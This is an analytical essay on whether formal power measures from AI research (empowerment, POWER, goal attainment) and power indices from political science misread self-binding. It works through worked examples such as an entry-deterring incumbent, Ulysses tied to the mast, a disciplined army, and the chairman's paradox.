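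In the scores below, an outcome is an *end state*, the state of things when the case is over, and delay doesn't matter. If each course of action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can bring about. The goal-attainment measure treats each end state as a possible goal, and it also equals this logarithm if the agent pursues every goal competently. Heitzig and Potham's version discounts delay and requires every state, including the present one, to count as attaining some goal, which keeps the score from falling below zero. They drop that requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drop it and allow scores without discounting.

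### The incumbent and its rival

The entry game has three end states, in which the incumbent keeps the market to itself, shares it with the rival, or fights a price war. If the incumbent has no way to bind itself, the rival enters, and the incumbent can then share or fight. If it has visibly bound itself to fight, the rival stays out and only one end state is possible. The table also gives POWER for a patient firm when each end state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

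| | End states it can bring about | Empowerment and goal attainment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unable to bind itself** | sharing, price war | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| **Still able to choose whether to bind** | all three | log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| **Bound** | keeping the market | 0 bits | 0.50 |

An incumbent that has bound itself scores 1 bit lower than one that cannot bind itself, yet earns twice the profit. This is the misreading that the charge predicts. But the measures do reflect the ability to commit, which adds about 0.58 bits to the incumbent's score before the incumbent uses it.

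The incumbent's fall from 1.58 bits to 0 when it commits is not in itself a sign of error, because using any option has the same effect. The traveller at the crossroads has 2 bits until she takes a road and 0 afterwards, and an incumbent that shares the market also ends with 0. To judge what self-binding does to power, it is therefore better to compare a bound agent with a free one at the same moment than to compare one agent before and after it commits. The bound incumbent still has 0 bits and the free one has 1, so this comparison only partly answers the charge that the measures misread self-binding.

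The power to commit raises the incumbent's score only if the calculation includes the rival's reaction. If the calculation treats the rival's entry as certain, binding leads to a price war, which an unbound incumbent could start anyway. The incumbent can then reach the same two end states with or without the power to commit, so its score does not change.

When the rival's response is uncertain, the scores fall in between. If one rival in five enters regardless, an incumbent that can still choose has about 1.34 bits of empowerment and 1.40 bits on the goal-attainment measure. The scores differ because the two measures treat unreliable results differently. If every rival enters regardless, both scores fall to 1 bit.

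Some versions of empowerment can't represent such a reaction. When Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) score an agent in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, they treat everyone else's actions as noise that doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a rival modelled this way could never be deterred. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead give the other player a rule for acting that can depend on the state of the world. If that state includes whether the incumbent has published its contracts, the rival's rule could be to enter only if the incumbent hasn't published them.

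For an incumbent that is already bound, including the reaction changes the predicted end state from a price war to an undisturbed market, but there is still only one end state, so the score is still 0.

### Ulysses and the eight ports

Suppose Ulysses can land at any of eight ports beyond the Sirens' island. If his crew tie him to the mast and untie him once they are past the island, he can still reach all eight, so he has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If they leave him untied, he could also steer for the Sirens' shore, where he would die. That makes nine places, and log₂ 9 is about 3.17 bits. On this count, tying him up reduces his power by about 0.17 bits because it removes the fatal option.

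The count of nine is correct only if Ulysses would steer well while he listened to the song. He predicts that he would steer for the shore, whatever port he had meant to reach. If he is right, only one end state is possible without the ropes, so being tied up raises his score from 0 to 3 bits.

Having a rope available scores even higher. A Ulysses who can still choose can go untied and die on the shore, or have himself tied up and land at any of the eight ports. He can therefore reach nine end states, a score of about 3.17 bits. A Ulysses who has a rope but cannot resist the song scores the same as one who can resist it but has no rope.

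Empowerment is normally calculated on the assumption that Ulysses would steer well. In most of the research that Salge and colleagues review, the agent also chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to anything on the way. If Ulysses could do that, he would not need the rope, because he could decide beforehand to sail past the island and the Sirens' song would not change his course.

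A *closed-loop* version lets later actions depend on what the agent has perceived by then, but it still selects the best possible way of responding. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who use this version, explain that the selected behaviour is used to score the state and is "not a model of what the human will do". A better model of Ulysses would treat his later steering as part of his environment, like the wind.

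The goal-attainment measure can include such a model directly. If Ulysses has a probability c of resisting the song, he reaches a port he is aiming for with probability c, and he can certainly reach the shore if he wants to. With the exponent ζ at 2, his score without the ropes is

log₂(8c² + 1)

An even chance of resisting gives him log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 3 bits if he is tied up. He does better without the ropes only if c, his chance of resisting, is above about 94%.

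Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person making a single choice, the goal-attainment score is at least as high as empowerment if ζ is 1. They add that this no longer holds if the person makes mistakes. Ulysses without his ropes is an extreme example, with 0 bits of goal attainment and about 3.17 bits of empowerment.

Smaller weaknesses can also make it worthwhile to remove options. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing from a menu who is more likely to pick the item she wants than any other, but sometimes picks wrongly. Each extra item gives her another goal she might attain and another way to go wrong. If she is nine times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular alternative, the scores are:

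| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal attainment | Empowerment, if she is free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 | 37.5% | 1.17 bits | 4 bits |

Her goal-attainment score is highest with eight items, so discarding half of a sixteen-item menu would raise it, although her empowerment would fall by 1 bit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power similarly, as roughly how many goals a person can choose to reach given what she knows, how well she can think, and how others behave.

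Such a measure depends heavily on its model of the person. A model that exaggerates the person's weaknesses will make almost any restriction look like a gain, including one she didn't choose. If the model wrongly assumed that Ulysses could never resist music, the measure would also give him a higher score for being tied up at an ordinary concert.

The horizon also affects Ulysses' score. The table below compares a measure that stops as the ship passes the island with one that continues until he lands.

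| | Tied up | Untied, if he would steer well | Untied, if he would steer as he predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon ends at the island** | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| **Horizon reaches the ports** | 3 bits | about 3.17 bits | 0 bits |

With the short horizon, being tied up never scores higher than being free. At best the two score the same, because Ulysses has one end state either way, and sailing on counts the same as dying on the shore. The benefit of the ropes shows only when he can choose among the ports, which this horizon leaves out.

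Salge and colleagues describe a similar limitation in a simulated world with a box that an agent can push. An agent that can sense the box has more empowerment near it, because the agent can leave the box in different places. If the box is too far to reach within the horizon, the agent's empowerment is the same as if there were no box.

A very long horizon can also hide differences. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead may be able to reach every square from every other, so all positions get the same score of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If Ulysses had years to sail between the eight ports, it would hardly matter which one he reached first, as long as he avoided the Sirens' shore, which nobody leaves.

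### Ten soldiers and their commander

It also matters whose options we count. Suppose ten soldiers hold a line, and each can stay or leave. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of who stays and who leaves, so counting the soldiers' options gives the army 10 bits. But if every soldier is going to run, only one of these combinations will occur, and anyone trying to use the army has 0 bits.

If the soldiers obey a commander who can order four manoeuvres, such as holding the whole line or letting the left wing fall back, the army has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each soldier, who had 1 bit while he could choose between standing and running, now has none. Scoring the soldiers one at a time would therefore show only losses. Comparing the army's 2 bits with the 10 it had on paper would show a loss of 8, although in practice it has gained 2.

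Researchers have defined empowerment for groups in different ways. Shah and colleagues score each member separately, by its influence over its own later state. Each member chooses the mixture of actions that transmits the most information about its own choices, given the mixtures the others are using. The calculation repeats until no member can improve its score by changing only its own mixture. Applied to the ten soldiers, this would produce ten scores and no figure for what the army can do.

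Shah and colleagues tested their definition on a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. As the flock settled on a common direction, the average member's empowerment fell, because each had less influence over its own heading. When the agents acted to increase their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. A drilled army resembles the aligned flock, so a measure of this kind would show drill as a loss for every soldier. But the simulation gives little evidence about what the group gains, since nobody was directing the flock.

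In another simulation, 99 agents acted to increase the empowerment of a single "leader". The leader's score rose, while the others lined up with each other and lost much of their own freedom to turn. But the score measured the leader's control over its own heading, not over theirs, and the leader ended up flying against the rest of the flock. It had not gained the kind of power a commander gains when soldiers give up their options to follow orders.

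A group can also have a single score. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define *joint empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state. They describe it as the group's empowerment "if seen as a single organism". It is at least as high as any member's own empowerment. To train teams of AI agents to respond to one another, they added this score to the reward the agents earned for the task.

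The ten soldiers have a joint empowerment of 10 bits even if they are about to run, because the measure takes the maximum over everything they could do together. Treating an army as a single organism assumes that its members will carry out any joint plan, but armies need discipline because their members may not. Ordinary empowerment similarly assumes that Ulysses' later self will carry out any plan his earlier self makes.

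Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, examine how much a group gains from coordination by comparing the capacity of two agents who choose independently with their capacity when they can coordinate. If each agent affects a separate part of the world, coordination can only reduce how much they transmit, because it makes one agent's action predictable from the other's. The ten soldiers formally fit this case, since each man determines only whether his own place is filled.

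Coordination helps when the agents' actions interfere. In one of Capdepuy and colleagues' examples, two agents each send a 0 or a 1. If they agree, the result is the number they both sent, and if they disagree, it is random. Agents who choose independently have a joint capacity of 0.5 bits, while agents who always match have 1 bit. Giving up the freedom to disagree therefore doubles their joint capacity. In their numerical searches, Capdepuy and colleagues found no case where coordination more than doubled it.

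The gain is often smaller. Capdepuy and colleagues also put two agents next to each other on a row of tiles. Each could move left, move right or stay, but they could not share a tile. Coordination raised their capacity from 2.5 bits to about 2.58. When they started with two empty tiles between them, coordination added nothing because they could not get in each other's way. So even a measure that assumes perfectly obedient agents can show a benefit from acting together, but only if the outcome is described in a way that includes what they achieve jointly. An army that has to hold a hill is more like the guards at the gate than the soldiers on paper, because a soldier who stands his ground may achieve nothing if the others run.

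Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also measure a group's collective power by how well it would attain collective goals, but they do not develop the idea. Given a realistic model of the soldiers, this measure would not count manoeuvres they would never carry out.

Whether to measure the group or its members depends on the question. If a historian wants to know whether discipline made an army more powerful, the soldiers' individual scores are misleading. But those scores correctly reflect the loss of control for a conscript who wanted to go home. The army's 2 bits may belong mainly to its commander, since he chooses the manoeuvre. But members of a group can also gain influence by binding themselves, as when voters raise their own voting-power index by joining a bloc.

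### Widening and narrowing

With realistic behaviour in the model, self-binding raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others:

| | No way to bind | Still able to choose | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent** | 1 bit | about 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| **Ulysses** | 0 bits | about 3.17 bits | 3 bits |
| **Army** | 0 bits | about 2.32 bits | 2 bits |

The army's middle figure is log₂ 5 because a commander who has not yet imposed discipline can choose any of the four manoeuvres or the rout.

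Let U be the set of end states the agent can bring about if it remains unbound, and B the set it can bring about once it is bound, given how everyone will actually behave. When each course of action has a definite result, binding changes the score by

log₂ |B| − log₂ |U|

where the bars mean the number of end states in the set.

The earlier proof that losing options cannot raise a score applies when everything in B is also in U. That condition fails for Ulysses. Given how he would really steer, U contains only the Sirens' shore, while B contains eight ports he could not have reached without the ropes. The binding removes options while the song lasts, but it widens what he can bring about overall. Discipline does the same for the army. In both cases, a better model of behaviour is enough to correct the score.

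Binding itself leaves the incumbent able to bring about only the outcome it prefers. U contains a shared market and a price war, and B contains only an undisturbed market. Even if the model predicts the rival's reaction perfectly, the score falls from 1 bit to 0, because the formula depends on the number of end states, not on how much the incumbent wants each one.

This is deliberate, and one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires it. Swapping the labels on two outcomes also leaves empowerment unchanged. It leaves POWER unchanged here too, because every end state's reward comes from the same distribution.

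The measures use so little information that they give the same score to a Ulysses who is certain to get home and one who is certain to die on the way. If he changes his orders and tells his crew to tie him up, ignore him for the rest of the voyage, and take him home to Ithaca, he has one possible end state and scores 0 bits. An untied Ulysses who steers for the Sirens also has one possible end state, so he scores 0 bits too.

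In other cases from the earlier sections, self-binding can raise the score or lower it. Suppose a ruler can get a loan only if he gives up the ability to default, and the loan would pay for any one of four equally profitable projects. Binding himself then raises his score from 0 to 2 bits. A government that hands over monetary policy may lower its score. If people expect 3% inflation, it might be able to choose 0%, 1%, 2% or 3%, which is 2 bits. If it commits itself to 0% and people believe it, it has 0 bits but gets a better result than any of those four choices would have given it.

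Where the case ends can determine which kind of binding it is. Suppose the incumbent will spend its profits on one new project, and that it could afford any of eight with a profit of 10, but only two with a profit of 5 and none with a profit of 0. Once bound, it has eight end states, or 3 bits. Unbound, it can share the market and choose between two projects, or fight and afford none, which gives it three end states, or about 1.58 bits. Including the choice of project in the case changes the measured effect of binding from a loss of 1 bit to a gain of about 1.42 bits.

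A binding that narrows the outcomes an agent can reach today may widen them next year, since many people bind themselves to get money, allies or time that they can later use for other things. This weakens the charge against the measures but doesn't remove it, because some people want an outcome for its own sake. An incumbent baker who simply wants to spend her retirement running the only bakery in town gains nothing on these measures by keeping her rival out.

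### Visible and secret bindings

Another argument against counting options does not depend on any particular formula. Suppose two incumbents have signed identical contracts that oblige them to fight any rival that enters. One publishes its contracts, so its rival stays out and it earns 10. The other keeps its contracts secret, so its rival enters, expecting to share the market. That incumbent then has to fight a price war and earns 0.

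By the time the rivals are deciding, the two incumbents have the same option set, since each can only fight if a rival enters. Any function of the option set alone therefore gives them the same score. But one of them controls its market much better than the other, so no such function can correctly measure effective control. Weighting the options by how much the incumbent values them would not help, because both incumbents have the same preferences.

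Game theorists' models of commitment often assume that the follower can see what the leader has committed to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a game in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5, and points out that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe "is not a leader". Earlier research by Bagwell and by van Damme and Hurkens showed that even slight noise in what the follower sees can affect the leader's advantage, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

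A small cost of observing the leader's action can have a similar effect. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay a little to observe the action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if she could not observe it at all. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check. But if she doesn't check, the leader has no reason to stick to an action meant only to influence her. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if people are not perfectly rational, so real commitments may be less fragile than this result suggests. In either case, the value of a commitment depends on facts about the observer that do not appear in the leader's option set.

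A defender of option counting might answer that the two incumbents have different options, since only the one with published contracts can keep its market. This answer defines options by their results, which depend on what the rival knows. A defender who gives it therefore concedes that a list of the actions an agent can take is not enough to measure its power.

Some economists who study freedom of choice have made a related change. Bervoets argues in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes* that option-set measures are based on the assumption that people control which outcome they get, and that people lose some of this control when they interact. He therefore compares *game forms*, which specify what everyone can do and what results from each combination of choices.

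Rommeswinkel's *Measuring Freedom in Games* also takes into account how people interact. It measures freedom by the mutual information between players' strategies and their outcomes. Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on how players are likely to behave. An incumbent that is certain to share the market if it is free to do so has the same mutual information as one that is bound to fight, because both strategies are certain. By this measure, the incumbent neither loses nor gains freedom by binding itself.

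Empowerment depends on the channel from actions to outcomes, not just on the option set, and that channel can include what other people know. The visibility argument therefore does not refute it in every case. Suppose two rulers are equally unable to default, and each wants to borrow for one of four projects, but only one can prove to lenders that he must repay. He gets the loan and has 2 bits, while the other is refused and has 0. Empowerment correctly distinguishes them even though both had the same plans available. It does not distinguish the incumbent with published contracts from the one with contracts in a drawer. Each has one possible end state and so 0 bits, although the first has an undisturbed market and the second has a price war.

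## Is getting one's way the same as having power?

A defender of the measures could accept all these scores and deny that any of them is a mistake. The incumbent that publishes its contracts does better than the one that leaves them in a drawer, but doing well and having power may be different things. The argument runs as follows:

1. Power is an ability. It consists of what an agent could do, whether or not it wants to.
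2. Getting what one wants is success, and an agent can succeed without being able to bring the result about.
3. An increase in success is therefore not evidence of an increase in power.
4. An agent that has bound itself can bring about fewer outcomes than if it were unbound.
5. So binding reduces an agent's power even when it makes the agent more successful, and the lower score is correct.

### Power as an ability

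The political theorist Peter Morriss gave an influential account of power as an ability, and used the term *exercise fallacy* for confusing having a power with using it. As Braham and Holler (2005) illustrate in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress has the power to override a veto even if the president never vetoes anything.

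On this view, an agent's wishes don't affect its power either. Braham and Holler imagine a Robinson Crusoe who can use his computer to read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and will never play the opera, but he is able to. An incumbent that would never choose a price war still has the power to start one. If it signs contracts that oblige it to fight, it loses the power to share its market, even if it didn't want to share.

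Morriss also distinguished ability from *ableness*, roughly what someone can do in her actual circumstances. A pianist without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, considers the distinction important for measurement. Ulysses at the mast still has the ability to steer a ship, but the ropes take away his ableness. The defence has to be about ableness, because the measures score what an agent can bring about from a particular situation.

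### Luck and success

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave the best-known reason for separating success from power. As Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005), he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. For someone who tries,

success = luck + decisiveness

If a country has a 70% chance of getting the trade rules it wants by doing nothing and a 75% chance if it lobbies for them, nearly all of its success is luck. Lukes and Haglund point out that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, then on Barry's account Mexico is luckier but not more powerful. In an extreme case, Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, observes that a slave whose preferences always match his master's would always be successful,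 although he might have no power.

An agent can also have more power and less success. In the *chairman's paradox*, which Robin Farquharson noticed in the 1960s, the committee member who breaks ties can do worse than the others. Suppose three people with one vote each are choosing a city for a conference, and one of them, the chair, breaks any tie.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
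|---|---|---|---|
| **Chair** | Rome | Paris | London |
| **Ben** | Paris | London | Rome |
| **Carla** | London | Rome | Paris |

If they all vote for their first choices, there is a three-way tie and the chair picks Rome. Ben can foresee this, and Rome is his last choice, so he votes for London. London wins by two votes to one, and the chair gets her last choice.

The chair could do better by publicly giving the tie-breaking vote to Ben. Carla would then be the one to fear a tie, because Ben would settle it in favour of Paris. She would vote for Rome, and the chair would get her first choice. A defender of the measures would say, it seems naturally enough, that the chair has given up power and gained success. Braham finds that chairs also do worse on average over all possible strict rankings if everyone votes strategically, but they do better than the other members if people can be indifferent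 between alternatives.

These cases show that success and power can differ, but not that self-binding reduces power. Ulysses and the army can bring about no fewer outcomes when bound, once we allow for how they would really behave. The incumbent can bring about fewer, but its success isn't luck, since an ordinary rival would have entered if the incumbent had not signed the contracts.

Barry's own definition of power even favours the bound incumbent. He held that an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. Dowding similarly defined power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all the situations that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. To apply this to the entry game, suppose rivals differ in how much they value being in the incumbent's town, apart from the profits, and that this value is equally likely to be anything from −10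 to 10. A rival that expects to share the market would earn 5 by entering, so it stays out only if the town is worth less than −5 to it. A rival that expects a price war would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out if the town is worth less than 5 to it.

| | Chance of keeping the market, over all rivals | Outcomes it could bring about with an ordinary rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Unable to bind itself** | 25% | 2 of 3 |
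| **Still able to choose whether to bind** | 75% | 3 of 3 |
| **Bound** | 75% | 1 of 3 |

In Barry's terms, the incumbent has a 25% chance of getting its way by luck, and its contracts add 50 percentage points to that chance. The two columns measure different things because Barry and Dowding hold the agent's aim fixed and vary other people's preferences, while the measures from AI research consider many different aims. A defender can use Barry's account to show that success isn't power, but not that the bound incumbent has little power.

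### The dispute over voting power

Political scientists have had a similar argument about voting. Traditional indices, such as the Penrose–Banzhaf index, leave out voters' preferences. Suppose a law needs the approval of a federal government and at least one of two provinces. The index gives the federal government a score of 3/4 and each province 1/4. But the government can offer one province almost nothing for its approval, and turn to the other if the first refuses. A province that cares only about its own gains will accept. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén concluded from such cases that the provinces are more or less powerless.

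The example assumes that the provinces can't bind themselves to hold out together. If they signed an enforceable pact to approve nothing until both were satisfied, neither could accept a poor offer alone, and the government would have to bargain with both. Each province would still score 1/4, while the government's score would fall from 3/4 to 1/4. The index would therefore show that the government had lost power, but not that the provinces could now expect better terms.

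Braham and Holler think that adding a player's own preferences to a measure of her power confuses being unwilling with being unable. They compare this to the confusion of a boy in a Lewis Carroll novel, who says he can learn more if he likes but can't if he doesn't like. They argue that a player's power depends only on the game form, which doesn't include anyone's preferences. But they leave open whether a measure of one player's power may take account of what the other players want.

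Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, instead measure a player's power by how far the outcome would move if that player acted differently or wanted something different. If three people vote on a budget and the middle proposal wins, a small change in what one person wants affects the outcome only if that person is the middle one. In another of their examples, someone makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters and needs four of their votes. On average, the outcome moves by 0.625 units when the proposer's ideal policy moves by one unit, and by 0.15 units when a single voter's does.

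Both sides agree that success isn't power. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) revisits an earlier index that scores players by how close the outcome usually comes to what they want. Napel and Widgrén criticize the index for scoring players this way. They imagine a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. Because he often wants what his brother wants, the index rates him as more powerful than the boys who vote.

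*The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén, 2005), a reply to Braham and Holler, argues that preferences matter because other people respond to them. Its example is the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money could buy more or fewer imported engineering parts depending on what foreign governments thought he wanted them for. His preferences therefore affected the outcomes available to him.

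Neither side would say a committed player has much power once the commitment is in place. Suppose one incumbent has signed contracts that oblige it to fight, while another has an owner so proud that he would rather fight than share. Rivals know about both and stay away. On Braham and Holler's account, the proud owner has as much power as any other unbound owner because he could share if he chose, while the incumbent with contracts has less. They similarly compare a Robinson who is bored by Wagner but could still watch with one who has lost that option because of a phobia.

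Napel and Widgrén doubt that a sharp line separates a phobia from a strong aversion. They would ask how the outcome depends on each owner. If rivals learned that the proud owner had mellowed, one of them would enter, so his preferences still affect what happens. The contracts would keep rivals out even if the owner who signed them mellowed, so by this test he has no power over the market after he signs.

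The disagreement that matters for self-binding is about the incumbent's power before he signs the contract. Napel and Widgrén's approach includes the rival's reaction. Otherwise, the power to commit would add nothing to the incumbent's score. Dowding likewise argues that strategic considerations belong in the concept of power. Morriss had warned against reducing power to the resources people use to exercise it. Dowding replies that this is no fallacy if one measures resources in relation to other people, since what money can do depends on how much everyone else has. A contract's power to deter also depends on other people.

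### Power as an effect on other people

Another tradition defines power by its effects on other people, and here it is much easier to see commitment as a gain. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently. He measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

P(B does x if A intervenes) − P(B does x if A does not)

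Myerson's formula for deterrence has the same form. In the entry game, 75% of rivals stay out if the incumbent publishes its contracts and 25% if it doesn't, so its power is 0.5. The philosopher Alvin Goldman connected power over someone with the ability to affect that person's welfare. The contracts count as an exercise of power in this sense too, since they reduce an ordinary rival's profit from 5 to 0.

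The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that Dahl's measure leaves out costs. Somebody who can obtain a small favour only by spending a fortune doesn't have much useful power. Harsanyi therefore added the *cost* of A's power, which is what A gives up in trying to influence B, and its *strength*, which is what B would lose by refusing.

Schelling's house buyer can illustrate both. The house is worth $20,000 to him and $16,000 to its owner, and he wants to pay $16,500. If he is free to pay more, the owner accepts his offer 10% of the time and otherwise holds out for $18,000, which the buyer pays. If he first makes an enforceable bet that will cost him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,500, the owner accepts his offer 80% of the time and otherwise refuses to sell.

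| | Buyer unbound | Buyer bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the owner accepts $16,500** | 10% | 80% |
| **Effect on the owner of refusing $16,500** | gains $1,500 | loses $500 |
| **Buyer's average gain** | $2,150 | $2,800 |

The bet gives the buyer power of 0.7 on Dahl's measure. It also gives that power some strength, because refusing used to benefit the owner and now costs him $500. In return, the buyer risks losing a house that he could have bought at $18,000. Binding himself is still worthwhile if the owner's chance of accepting is above about 61%. The probabilities in this example are assumed, but Harsanyi went on to derive them from what each side stood to gain or lose.

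Dahl's formula compares making the bet with not making it, so the power it measures comes from the buyer's act of binding himself. It doesn't show that he has any influence left afterwards. The gain also depends on how someone else reacts. A drinker who locks up his liquor when he is alone gains no power over anyone, unless one follows Schelling in treating his later self as a rival.

Power over others can be hard to distinguish from luck, because a successful deterrent may never have to be used. Dowding called capitalists "systematically lucky" insofar as politicians serve their interests without capitalists having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their ordinary business, since governments depend on the economy to win elections. Barry's *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002) argues that anyone who thinks voters have power over politicians must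 also accept that owners of capital have power over governments, even if nobody sees them doing anything.

Dowding distinguishes the powerful from the merely lucky by asking what would happen if someone challenged their interests. The powerful could respond, while the lucky could not. The incumbent with published contracts passes this test because it would fight any rival that entered. The incumbent with unpublished contracts also passes, even though its rival enters, so the test identifies an ability to punish rather than an ability to deter.

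### The slave who learns to want less

A measure could give the bound incumbent full credit by scoring only the goal it actually has. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin once described freedom in a similar way, as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, but he later withdrew this description because it implied that people could become freer by giving up their desires. Suppose a slave wants eight things and his master allows him two of them. If he learns to want only those two, the share of his desires that he can satisfy rises from 25% to 100%, even though his master allows him nothing more than before.

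Any measure that considers only an agent's current goal has the same flaw. An incumbent that cannot keep its rival out could reach the highest possible score by deciding that it liked competition. One could avoid this by using the incumbent's original goal to score it both before and after it changes its mind. Ulysses would then get credit for changing his circumstances to get what he already wanted, but the slave would get none for learning to want only what his master allows. This doesn't help with a slave who has never wanted more than that.

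The measures from AI research avoid the problem by including goals the agent doesn't have. Berlin gave a reason to include them when he wrote that a man struggling against his chains need not know how he will use his freedom. Someone who doesn't want to travel today still loses something if the government cancels her passport.

The philosopher Philip Pettit takes Berlin's argument further. He argues that if a prisoner can't become free by learning to like his cell, he can't become free by charming the jailer into leaving the door open either, because the jailer could lock it again. Freedom has to survive changes in other people's wishes as well as in one's own. By that standard, the incumbent's contracts protect it against keen rivals but leave it stuck if its own aims change. Ulysses also depends on his crew's wishes while he is tied up, since they could decide to leave him there.

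The economist Amartya Sen answers by looking at a person's *capabilities*, the things she is able to do or be. He points out that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. Someone fasting may eat as little as someone starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

Sen thinks a person can have control over what happens without always exercising it herself. If doctors treat an unconscious patient as she would have chosen, her wishes still guide what happens. Ulysses has this kind of indirect control when his crew carry out his orders. Sen also thinks the value of a set of options depends on which options it contains, so losing the chance to steer for the Sirens' shore need not be a great loss.

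### When the agent's aims change

Suppose the baker who wants the only bakery in town publishes contracts that oblige her to undercut any newcomer, and a rival who is keen to open one stays away. Some years later her back gives out, and she wants another baker to share the work. She can't cancel the contracts, so nobody comes. Her aim has changed, but the contracts and the rival are the same.

| What the definition considers | While she wants the town to herself | Once she wants to share it |
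|---|---|---|
| **Success in her actual aim** | high | none |
| **Success in that aim whatever rivals prefer** (Barry and Dowding) | high | none |
| **Effect on the rival** (Dahl's formula) | large | equally large, but unwelcome |
| **Ability to achieve different aims** (Morriss, Braham and Holler) | low | low |

As long as she wants the town to herself, much of the dispute is about the word "power". Everyone can agree that she keeps her market, that the contracts are the reason, and that she couldn't share it if she wanted to. One person may call this power and another may say she has used up some power to get what she wanted, but they would expect the same things to happen. They would disagree about the facts only if one of them denied that the contracts affected the rival.

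The choice of definition matters once she changes her mind. If power is success in her actual aim, she loses it the moment she wants company, and she could regain it by resigning herself to working alone. This seems wrong, because nobody has done anything to her. More accurately, she gave up the ability to share when she signed the contracts, and the loss started to matter when her aims changed.

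In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter argue that abilities, unlike mere dispositions, put agents in control, and that what distinguishes abilities is that agents exercise them adaptively. The baker's contracts aren't adaptive because they keep rivals out regardless of what she wants, much as salt dissolves in water regardless of what anyone wants. Braham and Holler compared power to solubility because both can exist without being exercised, but the comparison leaves out the agent's control over when to use power.

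The ability view is less helpful for the years when the contracts served her purpose. On that view, she scores as low as a baker who can only fight a ruinous price war, though she is far better able to keep the business she wants. A lender considering whether to give her a loan for a new oven would care more about how many rivals her contracts could deter than about how many other aims she could achieve.

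Her lost flexibility matters more if her aims are likely to change. Suppose having the town to herself is worth 10 a year while she wants it and nothing afterwards, and sharing is worth 5 a year throughout. Permanent contracts are then worthwhile only if she expects to want the town to herself for more than half of the remaining years.

Ulysses' aims change too, but he has himself tied up so that the new one will have no effect. He has good reason to disown it, since the song produces it and it would kill him, whereas the baker has no reason to disown a wish that comes from a bad back. She would have done better with five-year contracts that she could choose to renew. They would have kept the rival out for as long as she wanted, and a measure that covered more than five years would have included a shared market among the outcomes still open to her.

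## Measures that give credit for commitment, and what they cost

A good measure of the baker's power would count her contracts as a gain while they protected the business she wanted, and as a loss once she needed a partner. The standard measures count them as a loss from the day she signs. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that take more account of other people's behaviour or the agent's actual aims, but each needs information that the standard measures don't need.

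### Holding the other players still

In 2021, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to situations with several players. His example is a team project. How well one member can do depends on whether her teammates carry out her wishes, sabotage her, or pursue aims of their own. Stavrianos therefore fixes a strategy for each of the other players and asks how well she could do against those strategies:

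POWER = average over her possible goals of [the highest expected reward that any of her actions could earn, given the others' strategies]

This definition includes what other people do but not how they react. In the game of Chicken, winning was worth 10, swerving 0 and a crash −90. Suppose a driver only ever has these rewards, so that there is nothing to average. His POWER is then:

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
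|---|---|---|
| **He can still steer** | 0 | 10 |
| **He has torn off his steering wheel** | −90 | 10 |

Tearing off the wheel doesn't help him in either column. It helps in the real game because the other driver sees it and swerves instead of going straight, which moves the outcome from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The definition can't account for this change because it treats the other driver's choice of column as fixed.

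Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, raised this case in a comment under the post. He wrote that a driver who convinces his opponent that he will tear off his steering wheel comes first in "logical time", meaning that the opponent has to treat the driver's choice as settled. Turner found this kind of power intriguing but considered it out of scope because the project was about competition for resources.

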